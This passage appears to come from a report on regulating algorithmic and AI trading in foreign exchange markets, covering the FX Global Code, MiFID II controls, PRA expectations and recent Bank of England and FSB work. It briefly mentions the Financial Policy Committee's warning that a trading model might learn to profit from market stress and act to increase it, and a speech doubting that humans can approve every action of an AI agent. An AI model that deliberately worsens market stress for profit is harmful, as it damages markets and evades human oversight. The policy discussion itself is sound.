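Central banks and market participants from 20 jurisdictions wrote the FX Global Code, according to the *FX Global Code* page of the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), which maintains the Code. By December 2024, 1,328 entities had signed up, though some may have been counted twice. The Code is mainly about honest dealing. In Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Risk, Transparency in Focus for Global FX Code Review* (2024), a Bank of Mexico official credits it with helping to prevent the kinds of manipulation seen in earlier scandals.

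Some of its principles are still relevant to price shocks. A dealer holding a client's stop-loss order should warn the client that the dealer's own trades might trigger it, and must not trade to push the price to the stop-loss level. Anyone handling an order large enough to move the market should take particular care.

The latest revision of the FX Global Code did little about algorithms. GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025) lists changes to five of the 55 principles, covering client data, the handling of some orders and the risk that one side of a trade fails to pay. The previous revision went further, with GFXC's *Outcomes of the 3-year Review of the FX Global Code* (2021) introducing a standard template that clients can use to question providers about their algorithms. The next review is due in 2027. According to Lambert's *FX Code Review will Include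 Digital Asset Tech, Assess Pre-Hedging Guidance* (2026), a working group will consider how new technology affects markets.

The main EU law is MiFID II, which has applied since 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must have the pre-trade limits, kill switch and testing described above, and monitor their programs in real time. Trading venues must be able to halt trading after a sharp price move. These duties apply to "financial instruments", which include currency futures, options and most forward contracts but not spot trades. Britain kept this framework when it left the EU.

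If a bank uses the same software for spot trades and forwards, the legal controls on one probably protect the other too. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, went further in 2018, when it published expectations for algorithmic trading that explicitly included spot currencies. Those expectations do not apply to most non-bank firms that make markets in currencies.

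BIS investigators examining spot platforms after the sterling event found no requirement for trading halts. EBS and Reuters Matching checked orders before accepting them, but neither had a circuit breaker.

### Proposals for AI

Official work on AI trading has so far produced warnings, surveys and questions, but no new rules for currency markets.

On 9 April 2025, the day the US paused its tariffs, the Bank of England published the views of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. The Committee warned that a crisis could be worse if many firms relied on the same or similar models. It also said a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to increase it.

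The Committee chose to monitor these risks through surveys, market data and conversations with firms. It listed exercises covering the whole financial system and reports of AI-related incidents as possible later steps. It also said its existing work on borrowing by hedge funds and other non-banks might have to change if AI made trading much more correlated.

On 1 April 2026 the Bank described its work on AI in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The Board's recommendations are not legally binding, so it would be up to national regulators to put them into practice.

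In a speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not discuss currencies or say who would operate such a switch. The speech also cast doubt on human approval, the main safeguard firms rely on today, because a person is unlikely to be able to approve every action an AI agent takes.

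A kill switch for AI would have to identify which orders came from AI. Firms covered by MiFID II must record which algorithm produced each order, but spot currency trading has no equivalent rule. Stopping all automated orders would be simpler but could do serious damage, because algorithms also supply liquidity. They supplied about half the liquidity even in the first 23 minutes after the Swiss National Bank's announcement in 2015.
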